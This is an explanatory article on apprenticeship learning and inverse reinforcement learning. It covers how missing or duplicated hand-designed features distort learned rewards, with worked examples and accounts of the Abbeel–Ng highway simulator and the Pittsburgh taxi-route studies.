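# How the choice of hand-designed features shapes the reward learned in apprenticeship learning

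## Learning a reward from demonstrations with a fixed list of features

In apprenticeship learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The expert is usually a person, such as a driver or someone guiding a robot arm. In the classic method, the program first infers a reward function, a rule that scores every situation, that would make sense of the expert's behaviour. It then trains a policy, a way of acting, that collects as much of that reward as possible. Researchers call the first stage inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a person supplies the reward and the program finds the behaviour.

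In the classic approach, the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number computed from the situation, such as the distance to the nearest car. A person chooses the features beforehand and the program learns only the weights, so it can learn the expert's preferences only in terms of those features.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the method its standard form and used highway driving to explain why it is needed. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. To write a reward by hand, someone must choose a numerical weight for each of these preferences relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write that reward with any confidence. They reported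 that, in practice, engineers repeatedly adjust a handwritten reward until the behaviour looks right.

A robot could copy the expert's actions directly instead of learning a reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook forthcoming from Cambridge University Press, shows the weakness of this approach with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Learning to turn right at a particular intersection doesn't help the robot at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned to favour high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through unfamiliar streets.

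### Policies, rewards and feature expectations

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, which for a car might be its lane and the positions of the cars around it. The learner takes an action, such as steering left, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R assigns each state a number. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the expected total of the discounted rewards it collects.

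Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise a linear reward

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Here φ(s) is the list of k features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is the list of weights. The learner knows φ but not the expert's true weights, w\*. Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

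The value of a policy then takes a simple form. Writing E for the average over the random start and everything random that follows:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

V(π) = E[ w · φ(s₀) + γ w · φ(s₁) + γ² w · φ(s₂) + … ]

V(π) = w · E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ] = w · μ(π)

The second line substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves the weights outside the average because they are constant. The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. With γ = 0.9, a feature that equals 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a car that never leaves the right lane scores 10 on a "right lane" feature.

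Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every reward the learner can express. For example, suppose two drivers behave identically, except that one signals before each lane change and the other never does. If no feature depends on signalling, both drivers get the same value under any choice of weights.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of the features makes the learner's job easier. The learner can do about as well as the expert without knowing the true weights w\*, provided that its feature expectations, μ(π), are close to the expert's, which Abbeel and Ng write as μ_E. If μ(π) is within ε of μ_E, the two values differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less, because the difference in value, |w · μ(π) − w · μ_E|, is at most the length of w times the distance between μ(π) and μ_E. Finding such a policy is called feature matching.

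### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature expectations by alternating between guessing a reward and finding the best behaviour for that reward. It needs the expert's recorded trajectories and a reinforcement learning routine that can find an optimal policy for any given reward.

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals over the m recorded trajectories.
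2. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats even the best of the policies found so far by the widest margin t. In symbols, t is the maximum over w of the minimum over j of w · (μ_E − μ(πⱼ)).
4. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
5. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w · φ(s), work out its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 3.

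Finding the weights is the same computation a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, and the other contains those of the learner's policies.

When the loop stops, a person can inspect the policies it has produced and choose one. The learner can also mix them by picking one at random at the start, with a set probability for each, and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its members, so the learner can compute which mixture comes closest to the expert's feature expectations. That mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. Abbeel and Ng also give a variant that replaces the margin computation with a geometric projection and needs no special solver.

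In a made-up example of the loop, γ is 0.9. One feature equals 1 when the car is in the right lane, and the other equals 1 during a collision. The car can follow any of four policies or a mixture of them.

| Policy | Right-lane total | Collision total |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at random | 2 | 4 |
| Never give up the right lane, hit slow cars | 9 | 1 |
| Use other lanes, hit nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Expert: right lane, but leave it to pass slow cars | 8 | 0 |

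The learner starts with a random policy. The expert beats it by the widest margin, 7.21, when the weights are 0.83 for the right lane and −0.55 for collisions. Under those weights the second policy is optimal even though it collides, with a value of 6.93 against the expert's 6.66. In the second round the learner must separate the expert from both policies, and the best weights are −0.39 and −0.92, with a margin of 1.31. The right-lane weight is negative, although the expert favors the right lane, because the mixture of the two policies closest to the expert drives in the right lane slightly more than the expert does. Under these weights the third policy is optimal. The third round gives weights of 0.11 and −0.99, with a margin of 0.88, and the expert's own policy is now optimal. The margin then drops to zero and the loop stops.

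### The guarantee and the number of features

Suppose the true reward really is a weighted sum of the listed features. (If part of it lies outside their reach, the guarantee weakens with the size of that part.) Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop then stops after at most

n = O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof follows the distance between the expert and the learner's closest mixture. That distance is at most √k/(1−γ) to begin with, and each round shrinks it by at least a fixed factor until it falls below ε.

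The other bound concerns data. For the resulting policy to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ [ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² ] · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. The square applies to ε(1−γ) and not to 2k, as the proof in the paper's appendix confirms.

The proof also shows why k appears twice. For each feature, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average over m trajectories is far from the true value. All k estimates must be accurate at once, and adding up their chances of failure puts 2k inside the logarithm. Each feature must be accurate to ε/(2√k) to keep the whole error vector shorter than ε/2. Squaring that tolerance puts a k in front of the logarithm. The remaining ε/2 allows for the learner's imperfect match.

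The bound thus grows a little faster than the number of features. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, so that no policy can be worth more than 10, the formula gives about 77,000 trajectories for 15 features and about 170,000 for 30. These figures cover the worst case, and far less data can be enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng ran their own driving experiment, with 15 features, on a single two-minute demonstration. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a learner with a handful of features can in principle cope with an enormous state space. If a designer instead gave every pair of state and action its own feature, the learner could express any reward, but k would equal the number of such pairs and the bound would grow with the state space.

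### Many rewards for one behaviour

The guarantee covers the policy but not the weights. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, since the proof uses only the match in feature expectations. In the made-up case above, the expert's policy is optimal under any weights that reward the right lane and penalise collisions at least as heavily. If the expert's true weights were 0.3 and −0.7, the learner would still finish with 0.11 and −0.99, and nobody could tell the two sets of weights apart by observing behaviour on that road.

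On another road, the true and learned weights could rank the options differently. For example, roadworks might leave only two options, one with feature totals of 9 and 1 and the other with totals of 5 and 0. The first scores higher under the true weights (2.0 to 1.5), but the second scores higher under the learned weights (0.55 to 0). A learned reward can therefore reproduce the expert's behaviour perfectly in training and still rank the wrong option higher elsewhere, even when the list includes every relevant feature.

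This ambiguity is older than the algorithm. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and named degeneracy, the abundance of such rewards, as a key issue. The extreme member of the set is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review that compares IRL with methods economists use to infer preferences from choices, describe a much larger family. Take any function h of the state, and replace the reward R(s, a) with

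R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The best policy stays the same whatever h is. Change the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, however, and two rewards from this family can recommend different behaviour.

Economists usually deal with the problem by adding assumptions. Rawat and Rust note that a common one is that the reward has a known form with relatively few unknown parameters. Assuming that the reward is linear in a short list of features is an example. This narrows the set of candidate rewards, but whether it keeps the right ones depends on how well the person who wrote the list knew what the expert cared about.

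### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. The ambiguity is worse when the expert makes mistakes. There may then be no useful weights that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, and the max-margin method can match it only with a mixture of policies.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among the candidates. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature totals, take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as close to random as possible. Any other choice would build in preferences that the demonstrations do not support. When actions have certain outcomes, the rule leads to the formula

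P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f_ζ) / Z(w).

Here ζ is a trajectory, f_ζ is the sum of the features along it, and Z(w) sums the exponential over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities total 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Mistakes no longer contradict the model, because it gives poor trajectories a low probability instead of ruling them out. When the environment is random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that also multiplies by the probability of each state transition in the trajectory.

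The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood L, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | w) f_ζ,

the expert's average feature counts, f̃, minus the counts the learner expects under its current weights. If the expert spends more time in the right lane than the current model predicts, the right-lane weight goes up. If the expert collides less often than predicted, the collision weight goes down. The adjustments stop when the two sets of counts agree, so this method too ends in feature matching. It differs from the max-margin method in producing a single randomised policy in place of a collection, and when actions have certain outcomes the optimisation is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions in which to get stuck.

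The amount of data needed can also depend less on the number of features. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the standard bounds on the error in the estimated feature counts grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. That agrees with Abbeel and Ng's proof, where the leading factor of k appears only when they combine the separate errors into one distance.

As Rawat and Rust explain, the original version is biased towards risk-taking in random environments because its entropy includes the randomness of the world as well as that of the policy. Ziebart and co-authors corrected this in 2010 by using causal entropy, which counts only the policy's randomness. Neither version guarantees that the learned weights are the expert's own, because the entropy rule chooses a distribution over behaviour on a principle of caution, without further evidence about what the expert wants.

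### The linear form since 2004

Abbeel and Ng thought the fixed list of features still needed work. They considered the linear assumption fairly harmless when the features are rich enough, but in their closing discussion they called for rewards that are nonlinear in the features and for work to "incorporate automatic feature construction and feature selection ideas into our algorithms".

More than two decades later, the linear form is still in use, alongside neural-network rewards that need no such list. In their textbook's account of IRL, Gammelli and colleagues define the reward as weights times features, derive feature expectations, and present both the max-margin and maximum entropy methods on that basis. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) apply maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward to a small grid world,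 where four features record the type of terrain on each tile. One of their simulated experts prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, but they share the same features and differ only in their weights. The researchers built both the experts and the feature list, so the list was certain to contain what the experts cared about. There is no such guarantee with human demonstrators, and Rawat and Rust say that one of the standing weaknesses of margin-based methods is that features inevitably leave out some of what mattered to the expert.

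## How a missing or duplicated feature changes the learned weights

A feature list can omit something the expert cares about, or it can record the same thing twice. Both effects are easy to calculate by hand for a driver choosing among three routes to work. Each route has a length and a risk, and the driver's true weights are −1 for length and −4 for risk.

| Route | Length | Risk | True reward | Share of trips |
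|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.035 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.705 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.260 |

The shares in the last column follow the maximum entropy formula. The exponentials of the three rewards are 0.0067, 0.1353 and 0.0498, and each share is one of these divided by their sum, 0.1919. The average trip has a length of 2.22 and a risk of 0.035. Suppose the learner has enough data to estimate these averages exactly, so that any error in the weights comes from the feature list.

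With both features, maximum entropy IRL recovers the true weights. The learner must match the driver's average length and average risk, and the route shares must add up to 1. These three conditions determine the three shares. The driver takes B 2.72 times as often as C, which is e¹, and the routes differ only by one unit of length, so the length weight is −1. The driver takes A only 0.05 times as often as B, which is e⁻³. A is one unit shorter, which adds 1 to its reward, so its risk must contribute −4.

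### Leaving out risk

Now remove risk from the list. The learner can only give the routes probabilities proportional to eʷ, e²ʷ and e³ʷ, where w is the length weight, and it looks for the w that makes the average length 2.22. Writing x for eʷ, the condition is

(1 + 2x + 3x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 2.224,

which gives x ≈ 1.409 and w ≈ +0.34. The learned reward favours long routes, although the driver dislikes them. The first step of gradient ascent already points the wrong way. At w = 0 the model treats the three routes alike and predicts an average length of 2. The driver's average is higher, so the weight goes up.

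The learner matches the driver's average trip length exactly but chooses routes in quite different proportions. It takes the risky route A on 23% of trips, compared with 3.5% for the driver, and route C on 45%, compared with 26%. Under the true weights, the driver's average reward per trip is −2.36 and the learner's is −3.13, which is 0.77 lower.

The error is more obvious on a new pair of equally safe roads, of lengths 1 and 3. The driver favours the short road by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, but the learner favours the long one by about 2 to 1.

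The sign of the length weight flips only because this driver minds risk so much. If the true risk weight were −2, the driver would choose routes A and C equally often, the average length would be 2, and the fitted length weight would be zero. If it were −1, the fitted length weight would have the right sign but be too small in magnitude, at −0.41.

The result also depends on the only short route being the dangerous one. If each length came in a safe and a risky version, the driver's choice of length would no longer depend on risk, and a learner with only the length feature would recover its weight of −1 exactly. But it would take the risky version on half its trips, compared with 1.8% for the driver, and get 1.93 less reward per trip. A learner can therefore have the right weight on every feature it is given and still drive worse than one whose weight has the wrong sign.

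Statisticians call the distortion of the length weight omitted-variable bias. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) relate their work on medical records to this bias in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL may assign B the higher reward and count a quarter of the doctors' choices as mistakes, even though all of them might have been correct. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers infer travel preferences, warns of a similar error. People may stay at home because they have children to look after or no usable transport, and a model that omits those facts represents the constraint as a preference.

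Benac and colleagues measured the effect of missing features by hiding variables from the learner. In a simulator of brain tumour treatment, with 30 monthly decisions on whether to give chemotherapy, standard IRL matched 93.7% of the expert's actions when it lacked only the least informative variable. It matched 91.7% with time and two tissue measurements, and 87.9% with time alone. In real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, it matched 63.2% of clinicians' actions with every recorded variable and 54.8% with time alone. Adding variables that predict treatment poorly to time raised the match only to 55.2%, so the number of features mattered much less than their relevance. These learners used neural-network rewards, which can combine inputs in complicated ways, but that flexibility did not make up for the missing variables.

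The same researchers propose a way to estimate how much information is missing. Their method fits one reward to all the patients, freezes it, and then looks for the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that makes the recorded treatments look close to optimal. In the tumour simulator, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as they hid more information. But the method assumes that the experts choose good treatments, so it counts a doctor's mistakes as missing information. It also cannot identify which variable is missing.

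### Recording the same thing twice

Restore risk to the list and add a third feature, fuel, which equals twice the length on every route. The driver's true reward does not depend on fuel. The reward the learner gives a route is now

w_length × length + w_fuel × 2 × length + w_risk × risk,

so the data fix only the sum w_length + 2·w_fuel, which must equal −1. The risk weight is still −4. Any pair of length and fuel weights with the right sum predicts the driver's choices perfectly.

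The learning algorithm therefore determines how the weight is split between the two features. Gradient ascent changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the expert's average for that feature and the model's, and this gap is always twice as large for fuel as for length. If both weights start at zero, the fuel weight stays twice the length weight. The condition then becomes 5·w_length = −1, so the learned weights are −0.2 for length and −0.4 for fuel. The split also depends on the units. If fuel were measured in units that made it 20 times the length, the length weight would end up near −0.0025.

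None of this matters while the driver has a petrol car. If the same driver switches to an electric car, the fuel feature is zero on every route, and only the length weight of −0.2 discourages long trips. Between the two safe routes of length 1 and 3, the learner now favours the short one by about 1.5 to 1, while the driver still favours it by 7.4 to 1. The learner also gives risk too much weight relative to length. It would accept up to 20 extra units of length to avoid one unit of risk, while the driver would accept at most 4. The learner would therefore take a detour of 10 units around the danger, which the driver would not.

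A different driver, who cares only about fuel and gives it a weight of −0.5, would have made the same trips in the petrol car. In an electric car, that driver would not mind distance. The learned weight of −0.2 is wrong for both drivers, and more trips in the petrol car would not show which driver made them.

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, state the general rule for linear rewards. They consider the discounted feature totals that follow from each action the expert might take, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of those totals, averaged over the states the expert visits. The weights w fit the demonstrations perfectly exactly when

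Σ(w − w\*) = 0,

where w\* are the true weights. The learner can thus add any combination of weights along which the totals never vary. In the route example, raising the length weight by 2 and lowering the fuel weight by 1 leaves every route's reward unchanged.

One proposed remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. In one version, a leader keeps changing the environment and a follower adapts to each change, so the leader gets new demonstrations without asking for them. If the environments differ enough, combining the reward estimates from each one recovers the true reward up to a constant.

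The theorem assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others. It can separate features whose totals coincide because of how the environment works, but not a feature that is by definition a copy of another. New roads would not help the petrol-car learner, because fuel would be twice the length on those too, but a few trips in the electric car would show that length alone has a weight of −1.

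Near-copies are also a problem when data are limited. Most of the information about the two features' separate weights then comes from small differences between the features, which noise can obscure. Rawat and Rust cite a similar result from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024). With finite data, the error in the learned reward depends on how far apart the training environments' transition probabilities are, so it is not enough that the environments differ. Kusaka and colleagues handle the noise by discarding directions in which the features barely vary. This keeps the weights from becoming very large, but it cannot recover information missing from the data.

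### How much a missing feature can cost

Abbeel and Ng did consider rewards that their features could not fully express. Suppose the true reward is

R\*(s) = w · φ(s) + ε(s),

where ε(s) is the part that no weighted sum of the features captures. (It is a different quantity from the tolerance ε in their algorithm, here renamed τ.) The value of a policy is then w · μ(π) plus the discounted total of ε(s) along the way. Subtracting the learner's value from the expert's gives

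V(π_E) − V(π) = w · (μ_E − μ(π)) + (expert's total of ε) − (learner's total of ε).

As in the original guarantee, the first term is at most τ once the learner has matched the expert's feature expectations to within τ. Each of the other totals lies between −max|ε|/(1−γ) and +max|ε|/(1−γ), because the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). In the worst case the expert collects the largest possible total and the learner the smallest, so

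V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ τ + 2·max|ε| / (1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, the value Abbeel and Ng used in their grid world, and max|ε| = 0.05, the second term is 2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 10. No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 100. The loss can reach 10 when the expert always visits states where ε(s) is +0.05 and the learner visits states with identical features where ε(s) is −0.05.

If the list omits a yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.1, the omitted part of the reward is either 0 or 0.1. Shifting every reward by 0.05 doesn't change which policy is better, so the remaining error is 0.05 in either direction.

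Abbeel and Ng describe this as a "graceful degradation of performance" and put the loss at O(‖ε‖∞), meaning at most some constant times the largest value of |ε(s)|. The phrase is fair in that the loss shrinks in proportion to the missing part, with no threshold beyond which the guarantee suddenly fails. But the notation omits the constant, which is 2/(1−γ), or 200 in this case. A loss of 10 looks modest against the scale of 100, which grows with the same factor, but the policies a designer would seriously consider may differ in value by much less than 10. The bound also covers only behaviour in the training environment, so it offers no protection on a new road if the length weight has the wrong sign.

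In practice, the larger difficulty is that nobody knows max|ε|. Matching the feature expectations doesn't reveal it, since the learner without the risk feature matched the average length perfectly. Comparing the predicted choices with the real ones is more informative. If the model took route A on 23% of trips and the driver took it on 3.5%, a designer who noticed the gap would have good reason to look for a missing feature.

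### Teaching risk and which feature to add

The bound above depends on the largest error in any single state. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, looked instead at how much of the expert's weight vector the learner cannot see. They assume that the true reward is w\* · φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1, but that the learner observes only Aφ(s). The matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, may simply pick some features from the full list, or it may blend them. The kernel of A contains every change in the features that leaves the learner's observations unchanged. The teaching risk is

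ρ(A; w\*) = max of w\* · v over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1.

The teaching risk is the length of the part of w\* that lies in the kernel of A. It runs from 0, when the learner's features capture everything that affects the reward, to 1, when they capture nothing that does. If A only selects features from the list, the teaching risk is the square root of the sum of the squared missing weights. In the route example, the true weights scaled to length 1 are −0.24 for length and −0.97 for risk, so a learner without the risk feature has a teaching risk of 0.97, and one without the length feature has 0.24. The learner with a duplicate fuel feature has a teaching risk of 0 because it lacks nothing, so the measure does not detect the duplication.

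Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations, as far as it can see them, to within τ. Haug and colleagues prove that the gap between their true values is then less than

τ / σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a direction visible to the learner, which is 1 if A only selects features. The proof separates the difference in feature expectations into a visible part, which the learner has made small, and an invisible part, which can be as large as diam μ(Π). The bound is loose for the learner without the risk feature, at 8.9 in the original units when the actual loss was 0.77.

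Haug and colleagues prove that when the teaching risk is positive, and under a smoothness condition on the set of achievable feature expectations, the truly best policy looks suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can express. Similarly, route B is the driver's best, but a learner with only the length feature will rank A first if the weight on length is negative and C first if it is positive.

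More demonstrations do not solve this, and perfect ones can make it worse. In Haug and colleagues' example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy heads right, then alternates between the last two cells. The learner cannot distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which heads left and alternates between the two worst cells, so it may copy either. A teacher who alternates between the third and fourth cells gives a poorer demonstration but makes the learner's worst outcome less bad, because the mirror image of that policy alternates between the second and third.

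They therefore propose that the teacher also supply features. This could mean installing a sensor on an autonomous car or pointing out a relevant quantity to a human pupil. The teacher chooses from a fixed set of teachable features, each time picking the one that most reduces the teaching risk. The learner then trains again with the added feature, and the process repeats. Without the restriction, the teacher could supply the true reward as a feature and finish in one step.

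Haug and colleagues tested this in grid worlds whose true features recorded which two-by-two block of cells the learner was in. In a 20-by-20 grid with 100 such features, they trained learners with random worldviews, five for each number of observed features from 1 to 100. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. Many learners did well despite high risk, especially when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones, because a learner then needs to know of only one good place and has time to reach it.

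In a smaller grid with a few rewarding blocks and a few obstacles, the method usually chose a rewarding block as the first feature to teach. The researchers then ran 100 comparisons with 70 randomly generated candidate features. Choosing features by teaching risk clearly beat choosing them at random. Simulating the learner with every remaining candidate and keeping the best did slightly better, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

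The drawback is that the teacher must know the true weights to calculate the teaching risk, and people usually use demonstrations because they can't write those weights down. A human teacher might still approximate the calculation by naming the most important thing the learner has ignored. In later robotics work, the robot itself detects that a feature is missing.

### Recent work on misspecified rewards

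Two recent theoretical papers relax related assumptions, but neither covers a driver who avoids a danger that no feature records. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose policy the learner cannot reproduce, but still assumes that the true reward belongs to the learner's class of rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts on a slightly mistaken version of the true reward, and finds that the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. This result still requires that the learner can represent the mistaken version.

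Kusaka and colleagues also assume in their theory that the features are correct, but they tested incorrect feature lists in a simulated building with eight heating zones. The leader chose the insulation and airflow, and the follower ran the heating according to a reward that the leader had to infer. With the correct features, the leader scored −129.6 (higher is better). The score barely changed when two irrelevant features were added (−131.8) or five (−130.9). When the follower's true reward contained interactions between zones that the leader's features could not express, the scores were still between −129.5 and −128.4. A leader that ignored the follower's reactions scored −153.2.

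These figures suggest that a wrong feature list can be harmless, but they are weak evidence that the learned reward was right. The score measures the leader's success, not how accurately the follower's weights were estimated. It hardly changed when the researchers fixed three of the weights at 1, although the true values were 8, 3 and 8. A leader that knew the follower's true reward did considerably worse than the one that estimated it, because its updates became unstable. This task therefore cannot show how much damage a wrong reward would do elsewhere.

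## Hand-chosen features in a driving simulator and on taxi routes

The main argument for letting people who know a task well choose the features is that they can often name what matters in it, even when they can't say how much each thing matters. The learner then has only a few weights to estimate, so it needs few demonstrations, and a person can read the weights afterwards and judge whether they make sense. Two early successes, one in simulation and one with real taxi drivers, show both advantages.

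### Fewer demonstrations in a grid world

Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had its own feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a 10% chance of carrying a reward of random size. The learner could move in four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and produced a random move. The expert followed the optimal policy.

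The experiment compared apprenticeship learning with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either imitating how often the expert took each action there or always taking the expert's most common one. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The copying method needed far more because it had to learn about 16,384 cells, while apprenticeship learning had to learn only 64 weights. The methods with one rule per region never reached the expert's level, however much data they had, because the right move depends on where in the region the learner is.

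Abbeel and Ng also gave one version of the learner only the features for regions that carried rewards, but not the sizes of those rewards. It needed fewer demonstrations than the learner with all 64 features. They plotted the difference but did not state its size. Their theoretical bound on the number of demonstrations is about 15 times smaller with 6 features than with 64, allowing a 5% chance of failure.

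Knowing what matters can thus replace a good deal of data. In this experiment, though, that knowledge was perfect, because the researchers had built the reward from the features. If the learner's regions were shifted by half a region in both directions, each would cover a quarter of each of four true regions, and the learner could not reward one quarter without rewarding the other three. If the best region, with reward r, bordered an unrewarded one, the learned reward would be wrong by at least r/2 somewhere. With γ = 0.99, the bound for incomplete features would then allow a loss of 2 × (r/2) / 0.01 = 100r, which is as much as any policy could earn, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The learner would probably do much better than that, since it could still head for the right area.

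### Five driving styles

The second experiment used a simulated three-lane highway. The car travelled at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could steer into any lane or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features recorded which lane it was in or which side of the road it had driven off. The other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where 0 meant a collision.

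In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first and preferred lanes further to the right, while the "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the traffic. The "right lane nice" driver kept to the right lane but left the road to avoid cars, and the "right lane nasty" driver drove off the road and came back to hit them. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

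The figures for the two right-lane styles show what the learner picked up. The driver and policy rows give shares of driving time.

| | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right lane nice:** driver | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.7058 | 0.2908 |
| Learned policy | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7447 | 0.2554 |
| Weight | −0.1056 | −0.0386 | +0.0929 | +0.0081 |
| **Right lane nasty:** driver | 0.0600 | 0.0033 | 0.2908 | 0.7058 |
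| Learned policy | 0.0569 | 0.0000 | 0.2666 | 0.7334 |
| Weight | +0.1079 | −0.0666 | +0.0590 | +0.0564 |

The nasty driver spent 6% of the two minutes, or about seven seconds, in collisions, and the learned policy came close to that. The collision weights are similar in size and opposite in sign, so someone who had never watched either car could tell which one to avoid. (The two drivers' lane shares are exact mirror images, which is a strange coincidence for separate drives, and the paper offers no explanation. A simple copying error seems unlikely, because each learned policy is close to its own driver's figures.)

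The lane weights are harder to interpret. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so adding the same number to all five position weights raises every reward equally and doesn't change the policy. Only the differences between these weights matter. The "right lane nice" driver's weight of +0.0081 for being off the road is 0.085 lower than the weight for the right lane, so its positive sign doesn't mean that the driver liked leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense. One exception is the "nice" driver, who was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but whose learned weights for those lanes were almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

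The experiment had no true reward to score the result against. The evidence of success is that the learned policies roughly matched the drivers' feature totals and looked right to the people who watched them.

### The same driver without the distance features

Abbeel and Ng did not repeat the experiment with fewer features, but their figures are enough to work out the effect. Without the ten distance features, the learner's only information about the "right lane nice" driver would be that the car was in the right lane about 71% of the time and off the road about 29%.

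A controller that leaves the road at random 29% of the time, whether or not a car is ahead, matches those shares. If its timing is unrelated to the driver's, it will be in the right lane for 71% of the time that the driver had pulled off to avoid a car, or about 21% of the whole drive. This controller would still score as well as the driver under any reward the learner could represent.

The max-margin algorithm would produce an even cruder result, because with only position weights, the best policy is to stay in the highest-weighted position whatever the traffic. The algorithm can match the driver's share of time in each position only by picking one such policy at random for each drive. It would stay in the right lane on about seven drives in ten, running into every slower car there, and stay off the road throughout the other three.

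Without the distance features, the learner also could not recover the driver's intentions. In heavier traffic, a nice driver might have to spend 71% of the time off the road, the same as the nasty one, and more driving of either kind would not help the learner tell them apart.

The result thus depended on a list that contained the right features. Such a list was unusually easy for the researchers to write because they had invented the driving styles and driven the demonstrations themselves, and every style was about lanes and collisions. Demonstrations from a stranger with their own driving habits would have been a harder test. The researchers had named speed, pedestrians and frequent lane changes among a real driver's concerns, but the list had no features for them.

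### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues studied real taxi drivers, whose aims the researchers had not set. They collected location data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles in and around Pittsburgh. They fitted the traces to a road map and discarded trips that were too short, circular or noisy. They then trained the model on 20% of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The map had over 300,000 road segments, which the first version of the model described with 22 features.

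*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) lists 16 categories of features in four groups and gives the counts for an example.

| Group | Categories, with example counts |
|---|---|
| Road type, in miles | Highway 3.3, major streets 2.0, local streets 0.3 |
| Speed, in miles | Above 55 mph 4.0, 35–54 mph 1.1, 25–34 mph 0.5, below 24 mph 0 |
| Lanes, in miles | Three or more 0.5, two 3.3, one 1.8 |
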